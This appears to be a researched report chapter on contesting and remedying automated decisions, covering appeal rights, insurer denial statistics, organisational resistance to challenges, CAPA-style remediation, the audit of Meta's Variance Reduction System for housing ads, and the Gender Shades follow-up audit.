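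Switching off an AI tool becomes harder once staff depend on it. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the sepsis model silently at the same time, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. When monitoring flags a problem with such a model, a medical director has to weigh the harm from its errors against the harm from losing its correct warnings. The decision will be easier if the hospital has another way to screen for sepsis and has practised using it.

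Hospitals are now adding tools that are harder to check. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use, in 73% of hospitals, was writing up consultations from recordings. Hospitals can eventually compare a sepsis warning with what happened to the patient, but later events won't reliably show that a note left out a symptom, so someone has to compare the note with the recording or with their own memory of the consultation. Rao and colleagues warn that human reviewers may not keep up as use of a system grows, so the first person to notice a mistake may be a patient who reads the note.

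## How can affected people challenge a decision, and do challenges work?

Challenging a fraud score that has stopped someone's housing benefit is harder than asking a doctor to correct a mistake in a consultation note. In the earlier council example, one applicant might be a delivery driver whose income changes each month and who has declared all of it. The tool could still flag the driver, and the council could then withhold payment for seven weeks.

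The driver could *contest the decision* by arguing that the council got this case wrong and should pay now. The driver could also seek *recourse*, which means changing one's own situation to get a different result next time, perhaps by finding a job with steady wages. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish contesting a past decision from seeking recourse to change a future one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that people who seek recourse accept that the decision was correct, whereas people who contest it do not. Recourse is therefore poor advice for the driver, who was already entitled to the money.

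The driver could also join other claimants in *contesting the system*, by demanding that the council stop treating changes in pay as a sign of undeclared income. That would probably take longer than an appeal, but if the driver only won an appeal over one payment, the council would still use the tool on everyone else.

### Rights on paper

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. Under Article 22, an organisation that makes such decisions must normally let people obtain "human intervention", give their point of view and contest the result. An organisation might try to avoid the article by having an employee sign off on each automated score. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023 by ruling, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision. Stewart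 (2026) notes in *Beyond Explanation* that the court didn't address whether people can test the system that scored them.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. People affected by a decision based on most kinds of high-risk system can ask the deployer what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article doesn't give them a right to appeal or to have a human review the decision. Like the Act's incident-reporting rules, it is unlikely to have much practical effect before December 2027.

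In the US, people's rights to challenge a decision depend largely on the state. Minnesota's privacy law lets people question the result of profiling that feeds into a significant decision, learn the reason for the result and see the data used. If the data were wrong, they can have the decision re-evaluated. California's privacy regulations encourage human review from January 2027. A business generally doesn't have to let people opt out of an automated decision if they can appeal to a person with authority to overturn it. Both states' rules cover businesses, not benefits offices, so the driver would need to rely on another law.

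### What would prove a decision wrong

Suppose the council tells the driver that the score was high because the driver's wages vary. This explanation is true and fairly clear, but it gives the driver no way to show that the council made a mistake.

Freiesleben and colleagues set out what would. Let $x$ be an applicant's true details and $\tilde{x}$ the details in the council's records. Let $p(x)$ be the real probability that someone with those details is hiding income, and $\hat{p}$ the model's estimate of it. The council stops payment when the estimate passes a threshold $\tau$:

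$$\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$$

The records may be wrong, so that $\tilde{x}$ differs from $x$, or the model may be wrong, so that $\hat{p}$ differs from $p$. Even if both are right, the driver may be honest. If 30% of people with a certain pay pattern hide income and the threshold is 25%, the council will follow its rule correctly and still wrongly stop payment to the 70 honest people in every 100 with that pattern.

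For each of these errors, Freiesleben and colleagues identify evidence that should lead a decision maker to reverse the decision by its own standards:

- **Incorrect data.** The driver shows that the council recorded one payment twice, and that the correct figure would bring the score below the threshold.
- **Conflicting models.** Another model with equally good support would have cleared the driver, so the result depended on an arbitrary choice between models.
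- **Overruling evidence.** Bank statements show that the driver declared every payment, which settles the matter whatever the score.

The driver could collect the bank statements without help, but could check the records only if the council handed them over. Finding a rival model would require the council's data and a statistician. Freiesleben and colleagues also describe what a decision maker should accept, but don't test whether organisations do accept it.

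### Do explanations help?

Researchers disagree about whether the usual explanations of AI decisions help people contest them. Much of the argument is about *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a small change that would have altered the result, such as "the council would have paid if your wages had varied by less than £200 a month". Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who popularised the idea in 2017, argued that these explanations would help people use their right to contest a decision because they identify the facts behind it.

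Huang and Grote are more pessimistic, arguing that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation, and that the information people need to contest a decision is often too complex to fit into one. Freiesleben and colleagues raise a further problem. Suppose the tool would have cleared someone almost identical to the driver. Common sense suggests that two such similar people should get the same result, so one of the decisions is probably wrong, but it could be the other person's. The explanation therefore points to a probable error without showing that the council should pay the driver.

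Explanations might be more useful if people could choose which changes to test. Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of "what if" questions to the model. Stewart's more detailed proposal would give people the right to make up to 50 queries to the version of the model that made the decision. In Stewart's invented example, a hiring tool gives Maria, aged 58, a score of 0.42, below the pass mark. Maria changes the graduation year on the application from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71.

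This result doesn't prove that Maria deserved 0.71, by Freiesleben and colleagues' reasoning, because the tool might be overrating the younger applicant. But it would be strong evidence that the tool penalises age, which the employer would struggle to defend. Stewart therefore treats such a result as grounds for an appeal in which the employer has to justify the difference, and doesn't propose automatic reversal. A company could cheat by making the test version behave better than the live one, as carmakers did in emissions tests, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced checks.

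### Five ways for a challenge to fail

Even a person with good evidence needs somewhere to take it. Stewart divides the obstacles into five types:

| Failure | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | A company rejects an application and gives no reason | A duty to explain |
| Explanation without evidence | A lender cites "insufficient credit history", but the applicant can't check the assessment or compare it with other people's | Access to evidence |
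| Evidence without a forum | A platform tells a user when it removed a post but offers no appeal | A compulsory appeal route |
| A forum without standards | A platform hears appeals, but its reviewers have no published criteria and can decide as they like | Published standards and precedents |
| Standards without remedies | A credit bureau admits an error and leaves the record unchanged | A duty to correct |

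Stewart argues that research and regulation have concentrated on opacity. To support the case that evidence matters, Stewart draws on 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries from 2012 to 2025. Among the 120 disputes that had ended, claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least some evidence of how the system behaved, and in only 1 of the 11 where they had none.

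Two American cases illustrate how access to evidence can affect a challenge. Eric Loomis challenged a judge's use of COMPAS in sentencing but couldn't see how the tool weighted its inputs, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the tool's use in 2016. In 2023, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission won a $365,000 settlement from the tutoring company iTutorGroup. The commission had compared results across applicants and shown that the company's software rejected older ones.

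The quality of the explanation made no visible difference to the outcome. Claimants with evidence succeeded about 94% of the time, whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four claimants who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

These figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Stewart stresses that lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and that claimants may drop a case when the evidence reveals no wrongdoing. The coding is another weakness, because Stewart coded every case alone and, in borderline cases, counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. Claimants who can do that are more likely to win anyway.

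The comparison of explanations is also a poor test. Because 93% of claimants with evidence succeed, a better explanation can hardly raise their success rate, and there are too few cases without evidence to learn much from. Explanations may matter most earlier, when they alert people that there is something to challenge, but court records can't show this effect.

Claimants with evidence can still lose if the law protects the defendant. Stewart classifies six suits against online platforms as having full access to evidence but failing because of Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. This classification seems doubtful, because courts dismissed several of the suits, including *Force v. Facebook*, before the plaintiffs could demand internal records. Moving all six to the group without evidence would widen the gap in success rates (101 of 103 with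 evidence against 1 of 17 without), but the six suits would no longer show that claimants with full evidence can lose.

### Few people appeal

Most disputes never reach a court, and some of the best figures on what happens to them come from American health insurance. Insurers often require *prior authorization*, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers the private plans that serve many people on Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older Americans.

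In 2024 these insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reviewed on appeal. That comes to roughly 380,000 reversals, while about 3.6 million denials went unchallenged.

Not all of these denials involved AI, and the figures don't separate the ones that did. Some insurers use it. Patients have brought a class action against UnitedHealth, alleging that it wrongly denied care using an algorithm called nH Predict. The company says the tool only advises human decision makers. The appeal figures still show how well a very large system of individual challenges corrects mistakes, whether a person or an algorithm made them.

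*Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (KFF, 2026) reports KFF's newest data, which are for 2025 and cover only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests. The insurers reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% in the insurance marketplaces that the federal government runs. KFF's earlier data had different coverage, so the lower Medicare Advantage figure doesn't show that appeals became less successful. The gap between the programmes may partly reflect differences in outside review. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which gives the insurer a reason to consider the appeal carefully.

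Now suppose an organisation wrongly turns down 1,000 people, 12% of them appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.12 \times 0.80 = 96$$

The organisation corrects 96 decisions, and the other 904 stand. Perfect hearings would help only a little, since 880 decisions would still stand. The organisation could do far more by reopening similar cases. If many of the 96 successful appeals resulted from one faulty rule, the organisation could search its records for everyone else the rule affected and reverse those decisions without waiting for an appeal.

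### Why the overturn rate isn't the error rate

An insurer can lose 80% of its appeals even if far fewer than 80% of its denials were wrong. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), covers a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. OIG found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. According to KFF, more than eight in ten appeals that year succeeded.

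Both figures can be right, because doctors are more likely to appeal the denials they expect to overturn. Insurers also reverse some denials because the doctor sends in missing paperwork, and those denials may have been reasonable given the information the insurer had at the time.

The 2019 figures allow a rough estimate of how many wrong denials appeals could have corrected. Of every 1,000 denials, about 130 were wrong. People appealed about 75 (7.5%) and won about 60. If all 60 reversals corrected wrong denials, appeals fixed about 46% of the errors. That is far higher than the 96 in 1,000 above because it assumes that people with wrong denials appealed much more often than everyone else. Even on this assumption, about 70 of the 130 wrong denials stood, and more did if some of the reversals were about missing paperwork.

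The overturn rate can't show which of two insurers makes more mistakes. A second insurer might get 600 of its 1,000 denials wrong and still have 75 appeals and 60 reversals, if fewer of its patients knew they could appeal. To learn the error rate, someone has to review a random sample of all denials, including those nobody challenged.

### Contesting the system

Group statistics are of limited use in an individual appeal. The driver could show that the council's tool delays people with irregular wages five times as often as others, but the council could reply that this doesn't prove the driver's own score was wrong. The same figures are much stronger evidence in a challenge to the tool itself.

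Pi and colleagues studied 43 challenges, many of them to whole systems. They found 87 candidate cases in a public database of AI incidents, two earlier academic collections and news reports. They kept cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when they learned nothing new from them. Most of the disputes were prominent, so the counts can't show how often an ordinary challenge succeeds.

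Public-interest groups took part in 31 of the cases, affected individuals in 26, unions and other groups of workers or professionals in 14, and regulators in 12. Affected individuals acted without any of these allies in only two cases. In one, Jake Moffatt won compensation after Air Canada's chatbot gave out wrong information about a fare. In the other, a customer accused McDonald's of collecting voiceprints at its drive-throughs and got nothing.

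The organisations resisted in six main ways, often using several at once:

| Response | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Justify the system | Boris Johnson, then UK prime minister, called an algorithm that set exam grades "robust" | 20 |
| Avoid scrutiny | Idaho claimed that its formula for setting disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret | 16 |
| Deny or play down the harm | An eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot | 15 |
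| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity | 15 |
| Restrict who can challenge, or where | São Paulo argued that data protection law didn't cover facial recognition on its metro | 9 |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring workers and continued the practice meanwhile | at least 5 |

Many challenges still achieved something. Organisations withdrew the system or the disputed feature in 16 cases, and 15 cases led to changes in law, policy or services. Five led to a technical repair, six led to little or nothing, and 16 were wholly or partly unresolved. A case can count under more than one of these outcomes. Only seven cases brought people compensation or restored them to their earlier position, and one of those is doubtful because the case summary describes the lawsuit as continuing.

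Only four of the 16 withdrawals came with compensation or a restored decision. In some of the others, nobody had yet lost anything. Apple, for example, dropped a plan to scan photos on users' phones before launching it. But organisations can also change a system without remedying past harm. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its bots before courts had resolved any of the families' lawsuits over harm to teenagers.

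Some successes were also partial or temporary. People with disabilities in Idaho sued in 2012 over cuts to their care budgets. They argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts by withholding the formula behind them, and in 2017 they won a settlement that required a new tool and better appeals. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt over its delays and appointed an official to supervise it. The work was still unfinished in 2026. San Francisco banned city agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. In 2024 a lawsuit alleged that the police had evaded the ban by using outsiders, and voters weakened the city's oversight of surveillance.

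Some challenges worked quickly. In 2020, UK students forced the government to drop the exam algorithm within days, after it had marked down nearly 40% of A-level grades. Doctors at Stanford did the same with an algorithm that left frontline staff out of the first round of COVID-19 vaccinations. Pi and colleagues note that in both cases the harm was immediate and clearly traceable to one organisation, which had an easy alternative. The UK could use teachers' assessments, and Stanford could let people allocate the doses.

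The council also has a cheap alternative, which is to pay first and check afterwards. But the council and the software company blame each other, which makes it harder to establish that either is at fault. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, used a similar defence against discrimination claims, arguing that it only supplied a tool and that employers made the decisions. The court let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, but more than three years after the first complaint, the case still had no final outcome.

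### When users run the audit

People can also work together to gather evidence before making a formal complaint. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how ordinary users notice a problem, raise awareness of it, test explanations for it and, ideally, get it fixed. Users can catch faults that a professional audit misses because they have different backgrounds and use the product in ways its makers didn't expect. One company spent months removing gender and racial bias from software that captions images, and learned only after launch that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

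The best-known example began in September 2020, when Colin Madland, a PhD student, noticed that Twitter's automatic cropping favoured Madland's face over a Black colleague's. Other users posted their own tests, such as tall images with Barack Obama at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other. Twitter had checked the software for bias before using it, but hadn't anticipated how people would use it. It apologised, and in May 2021 it removed the algorithm. Anyone could test the cropping by uploading a picture, without access to Twitter's code, but the council's claimants can't test its fraud tool in this way.

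*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) examined 17,984 tweets from this case and three others. At least three of the four cases led to some change, though the researchers had picked cases that attracted a lot of attention. They concluded that spreading the word and expressing anger seemed especially important in getting a response, more so than careful testing.

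This can produce a quick response, but it doesn't show that the users are right. In another of the four cases, people complained that Apple Card gave men much higher credit limits than their wives. New York's financial regulator, which could examine the bank's lending data, later found no unlawful discrimination.

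## What counts as remediation, and how is it verified?

When a complaint turns out to be right, the organisation has to choose a repair, and each kind leaves part of the problem unfixed. In the earlier example, the council's fraud tool delays entitled applicants with irregular wages five times as often as others. The council can choose from five kinds of repair.

| Kind of remediation | What the council might do | What it leaves unrepaired |
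|---|---|---|
| Model change | Retrain the tool so that varying wages no longer raise the score | Last year's delays, and any new fault the retraining introduces |
| Process change | Pay flagged claims on time and check them afterwards | The faulty scores, which still send caseworkers after the wrong people |
| Restricted use | Stop scoring applicants whose wages vary | Last year's delays, and faults that affect everyone else |
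| Withdrawal | Switch the tool off | Last year's delays, and any bias in whatever replaces the tool |
| Redress | Pay what it owes, with compensation | The cause, so next year's applicants will need redress too |

Changing the model is the most direct repair, and companies chose it after Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of face-analysis software. The council could instead restrict the tool by exempting people whose wages vary, but it doesn't record who they are and would have to start collecting that information first. If the company trained the tool on caseworkers' past decisions, withdrawing it may not help, because the caseworkers who take over may distrust irregular wages just as much.

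The council needs at least two of these repairs, one to stop the delays and another to provide redress for the 720 people it has already kept waiting. Organisations can easily stop after the first, as some did in the cases Pi and colleagues studied.

### Corrective and preventive action

ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical-device makers, requires them to find out why a fault happened, act on the cause and review whether the action worked. This procedure is called *corrective and preventive action* (CAPA).

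The procedure separates three kinds of response. A *correction* fixes the existing fault, as when the council pays a delivery driver the benefit it withheld. *Corrective action* removes the cause so that the fault doesn't return. *Preventive action* removes the cause of a fault that hasn't happened yet. For example, the council might check whether its rent-arrears software also treats irregular wages as suspicious.

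Device makers' procedures differ in detail, but a typical one applied to the council would run like this:

1. Record the fault: the two delay rates, the date, and the charity that reported them.
2. Contain it, by paying flagged claims on time while the investigation continues.
3. Find the cause, including why nobody noticed for a year.
4. Correct the individual cases and change whatever caused them.
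5. Prevent a recurrence, for example by adding the two delay rates to the monthly report.
6. Check on live claims that the changes worked.
7. Close the case, with a named person signing the record.

Containment is a separate step because finding the cause can take months, and applicants need their money in the meantime. ISO 13485 also requires companies to check that a corrective action doesn't make the device less safe or less effective. Applying the same rule, a council that raised its threshold would have to check whether it was now missing more fraud. SMACTR's remediation plan has no step for checking a fix.

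### When to close a finding

Internal auditors have a similar duty. Standard 15.2 of the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) requires them to confirm that managers have carried out the actions they agreed to. *A brief guide to follow up*, from the accountancy body ACCA, suggests settling the details with managers beforehand, such as how to treat a half-finished action, what to do when a deadline passes, and who may clear an action. It also allows for actions that managers have completed but that auditors still need to test over time.

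That last category matters most for AI, because an organisation can carry out an action in full without removing the fault. If the council agreed to raise its threshold and did so, an auditor could truthfully mark the action as complete, even though applicants with irregular wages would still be five times as likely to wait.

An auditor needs better evidence to close the finding itself, starting with a measure that everyone agreed on in advance. A council that chose its measure afterwards could cite the fall in total delays and ignore the ratio between the groups.

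The data should come from real use, and there should be enough of it. Suppose the company retrains the tool, and the true delay rates become 8% for eligible applicants with variable wages and 4% for those with steady wages. In an average month the council handles about 167 of the first group and 667 of the second. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{167} + \frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{667}} \approx 0.022$$

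or 2.2 percentage points. The real gap of 4 points is less than twice that, so a single month's figures could easily fail to reveal it, and the council might announce that the disparity had gone. Six months of data would bring the standard error down to 0.9 points and make the gap hard to miss.

Someone other than the person who made the fix should check whether it worked, and check again later, because drift can bring a fault back. Even a lasting improvement may have another cause. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank without any documented intervention, so a fix launched in 2018 could have seemed to work even if it had no effect. Where possible, it's better to run the system with and without the fix at the same time and compare the results, as outside researchers did with Meta's housing advertisements.

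### The first repair to Meta's advertising

A landlord who advertises on Facebook chooses an audience, and Meta's software then selects which members of that audience see the ad. Early criticism focused on advertisers' choices, after journalists showed in 2016 that Facebook let them exclude people by race. From 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues tested the software by running pairs of ads with the same neutral targeting, so that differences in who saw them had to come from Facebook's algorithms. They found that delivery was skewed by gender and race.

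Facebook's first repair dealt only with targeting. In a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance and others, it agreed to remove targeting options related to race, sex and other protected characteristics from housing ads. It also modified Lookalike Audience, a tool that finds people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and renamed it Special Ad Audience. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sapiezynski and other researchers later tested the new tool and found that the demographic bias persisted. In CAPA terms, the company had addressed only one of the causes.

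The US government challenged Meta's ad delivery algorithm itself. The housing department filed a complaint in 2018, and the Justice Department sued in June 2022, having already agreed settlement terms with Meta. The Justice Department described the case as its first challenging algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to withdraw Special Ad Audience for housing ads and to build a *Variance Reduction System* (VRS), which would make the people who saw a housing ad more like the people eligible to see it.

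The settlement did little for people who had already missed housing ads. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, and the Justice Department gave up its own claims for damages and restitution over the conduct. Its public summary of the case mentions no payments to users. Compensation would have been hard to arrange because people rarely know about ads they didn't see.

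### How the Variance Reduction System works

Ads on Facebook compete in an auction each time space opens up. Meta scores each ad by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond, then adding a figure for the ad's quality. If the software predicts that White users will respond more to an ad, it will win more auctions for them. Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) periodically checks who has seen a housing ad so far and adjusts the bid up or down for later users to correct the balance. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surname and postcode.

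The settlement measures imbalance with a quantity it calls *variance*, which differs from the statistician's term. Let $E_g$ be group $g$'s share of all the ads shown to the eligible audience over the previous 30 days, and $D_g$ its share of the times Meta showed this particular ad. Then

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |E_g - D_g|$$

Suppose women receive 50% of all ads shown to the eligible audience but only 38% of the showings of an ad for one rental flat. Men receive the other 62%. Each group's share differs from its baseline by 0.12, so the variance is ½(0.12 + 0.12), or 12%. Roughly speaking, Meta would have to move 12% of the ad's showings from men to women to match the baseline.

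Meta and the government agreed on numerical targets in January 2023, six months after the settlement. The Justice Department (2023) set them out in a letter to the court. Each target is the share of housing ads whose variance must stay within 5% or 10%, and it rises in three steps over the year. An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checked Meta's results every four months. The table compares the targets for ads shown more than 1,000 times with the results in Guidehouse's first and fifth reports, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023, 2024).

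| Share of ads with variance of | Target, April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less by sex | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 5% or less by sex | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10% or less by estimated race | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5% or less by estimated race | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

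Meta beat every target. Unlike most AI audits, the procedure also set consequences for failure. If Guidehouse couldn't verify a result, Meta had to explain the likely cause and say how it would meet the target in the next period. After two failures in a row, the dispute could go to court.

### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse and paid its fees, much as in a commissioned audit. But the Justice Department had to consent to the choice, and the agreement barred anyone who had already worked for either side on the matter.

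A bigger limitation was that Guidehouse relied on totals that Meta supplied for each ad. It recalculated every figure from those totals, and its results matched Meta's exactly. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not its counts of who saw the ads. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data, ran no test ads and received no information about costs.

Within those limits, Guidehouse looked for ways the figures might be misleading. Meta adds random noise to its race estimates to protect users' privacy, so Guidehouse invented a set of users and ads and had Meta process them 30 times. The measured variance of one invented ad ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% between runs. On average, the noise made Meta's performance look worse. With it, 32.9% of the invented ads came within the 5% limit, compared with 54.2% when Guidehouse did the calculation without it. In its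 fifth report, Guidehouse identified situations where noise could instead make Meta's performance look better, but concluded that they didn't affect its verification.

### Three gaps in the targets

The targets for VRS allow nearly a fifth of Meta's larger housing ads to exceed 10% variance by race. That is much weaker than what Assistant Attorney General Kristen Clarke promised when the two sides agreed the targets, which was that the Justice Department would ensure that VRS "addresses and eliminates discriminatory delivery of advertisements".

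Imana and colleagues found other ways Meta could meet the targets without helping anyone. The measure is based on how many times Meta shows an ad, not how many people see it. If Meta showed an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the baseline was split equally between men and women, the variance by sex would be zero.

The targets also count every ad equally, whatever its size. To estimate how much this could matter, the researchers examined about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes figures on spending and audience. A company allowed to exempt 19% of these ads from a fairness rule could choose the largest, which accounted for 78.9% of all views. The researchers don't report that Meta did this with housing ads, and political ads are only a stand-in for them. They recommend setting separate targets for large and small ads and having the reviewer check which ads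 miss the limit.

The third gap is *levelling down*, which means making groups more equal by giving the better-served group less. The targets do not prevent the total audience from shrinking.

### Testing the fix from outside

Imana and colleagues then tested VRS without help from Meta. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches VRS on, and once without the label. Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads, so the researchers instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, aimed at people from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and sex. The researchers ran 36 pairs, 18 to measure race and 18 to measure gender.

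VRS did what the settlement required. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS, but with it was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. The effect on gender was smaller because variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs, so Meta could have met most of a gender target for ads like these without intervening.

But the ads' mean reach fell by 9.82% with VRS on, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. These figures mostly reflect the same change, since budgets were fixed and the fall in reach alone implies a rise of about 11% in cost per person. Advertisers paid for the fix without being able to see it, because Meta doesn't report VRS's adjustments to them.

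Without VRS, the hair product ad went disproportionately to Black users and women. In four of its six tests, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups compared, including the group that had been underrepresented in the ad's audience.

The experiment has weaknesses. Outsiders can't see Meta's baseline, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the results of their own VRS ads, which assumes that VRS was aiming at the right mix. To stop the two ads in each pair competing with each other, the researchers showed them to different random audiences, so the ads may have faced different rival advertisers. The housing label may also affect more than VRS. Meta's developer documentation, *Ads and Commerce*, states that the label restricts targeting options, although the researchers kept targeting the same within each pair. The main weakness is that the ads weren't for housing,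 so the costs for real landlords and tenants could be higher or lower.

A 12% rise in cost might still be a reasonable price for fairer delivery, but the researchers' last experiment suggests that Meta could have avoided it. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In the vast majority of tests, the split campaigns reached more people in each group than a single $20 VRS campaign. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, and the researchers don't offer this as a finished solution. Meta would also have to split the budget for landlords, because the settlement forbids it to offer targeting by race or sex for housing ads.

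Meta had also extended VRS voluntarily to job and credit ads, where it has no legal targets. The researchers tested this with the hair product ad alone:

| How the researchers labelled the ad | Black share of the times users saw it |
|---|---|
| No label, so no VRS | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The results come from one ad and three audiences, but they suggest that VRS works much harder where a court can enforce a number.

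Both evaluations can be right, because Guidehouse verified that Meta met the agreed measure, while Imana and colleagues found that meeting it could leave fewer people seeing an ad. Neither tracked whether people who saw an ad went on to rent a home. They would still have to respond, apply and be accepted, and nobody has shown that VRS helped more people from any group to do so. The targets were a reasonable way to put the delivery algorithm under court oversight, but a target that also set a minimum number of people reached in each group would have addressed the harm more directly.

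### After June 2026

Meta's obligations under the settlement were due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether VRS is still running. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews, the latest covering ads up to August 2024. Guidehouse should have completed several more by the end of the term.

On 9 July 2026, ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks company policies, still listed Meta's rule that advertisers must label housing ads. This is weak evidence that VRS is still running. The label triggers VRS, but Meta was already identifying housing ads before VRS existed, so the rule could easily outlast the system.

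Outsiders could find out more by repeating the paired test, which uses only tools that any advertiser has. The budgets for all 36 pairs totaled $1,440. If an ad that used to skew heavily now reaches the same lopsided audience with the housing label as without it, Meta has probably switched VRS off or weakened it.

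## Do companies fix what audits find?

Anyone can repeat the test of Meta's housing ads, but researchers seldom check whether a company has fixed a fault they reported. The best-known exception is the follow-up to Gender Shades, an audit of software that guesses whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. For the original audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) in May 2017. Other companies build these products into their own apps, so one supplier's errors can affect people who have never heard of it.

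Some of the standard photo test sets were less than a quarter female, and in some only about one face in twenty had darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set from photos of members of parliament, 44.6% of them women and 46.4% darker-skinned. All three products were right about lighter-skinned men around 99% of the time or more, and did worst on darker-skinned women.

The researchers then followed a practice from computer security, telling the suppliers about the flaws privately before telling the public. They sent the companies the results, with company names removed, on 19 December 2017, and published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

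### The same test, fifteen months later

In August 2018 Buolamwini ran the test again with Inioluwa Deborah Raji, later the first author of the SMACTR article. They used the same photographs, which they had not shared with any company, and added two products that Gender Shades had not tested, one from Amazon and one from a small firm called Kairos. The table gives the gap in error rates between the group each product served worst and the group it served best.

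| Company | In the first audit? | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.52 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.71 points |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.37 points |

At the three audited companies, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Amazon's product, which was not in the original audit, misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

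IBM's repair was only about half complete, although its own figures made it look more complete. IBM had run its own version of the test and announced an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. Either method can be reasonable, depending on what customers do with uncertain answers.

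### Did the audit cause the repairs?

To isolate the effect of the audit, the researchers would have needed four numbers. Let $A$ be the average error rate on darker-skinned women at the audited companies and $U$ the average at the unaudited ones. The effect is the change at the audited companies minus the change that happened anyway:

$$(A_{2018} - A_{2017}) - (U_{2018} - U_{2017})$$

Nobody measured $U_{2017}$. In principle, Amazon and Kairos could have improved just as much as the others without any audit.

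The audited companies probably did improve more than Amazon and Kairos. To match even the smallest improvement at an audited company, Amazon would have needed an error rate of about 49% in 2017, roughly the same as guessing by coin toss. Kairos would have needed about 40%, worse than any audited product at the time.

It is harder to say whether they did so because of the audit. Raji and Buolamwini picked Kairos for comparison because it had discussed the issue publicly, and Amazon after news that police were using its software, so the comparison companies weren't chosen at random. The companies also differed in their data, customers and enthusiasm for the technology. IBM released its new version so quickly that it may have been working on it before it heard from the researchers. By August 2018, Amazon and Kairos had also had six months to read about Gender Shades. If the publicity prompted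 them to improve too, the comparison would understate the audit's effect.

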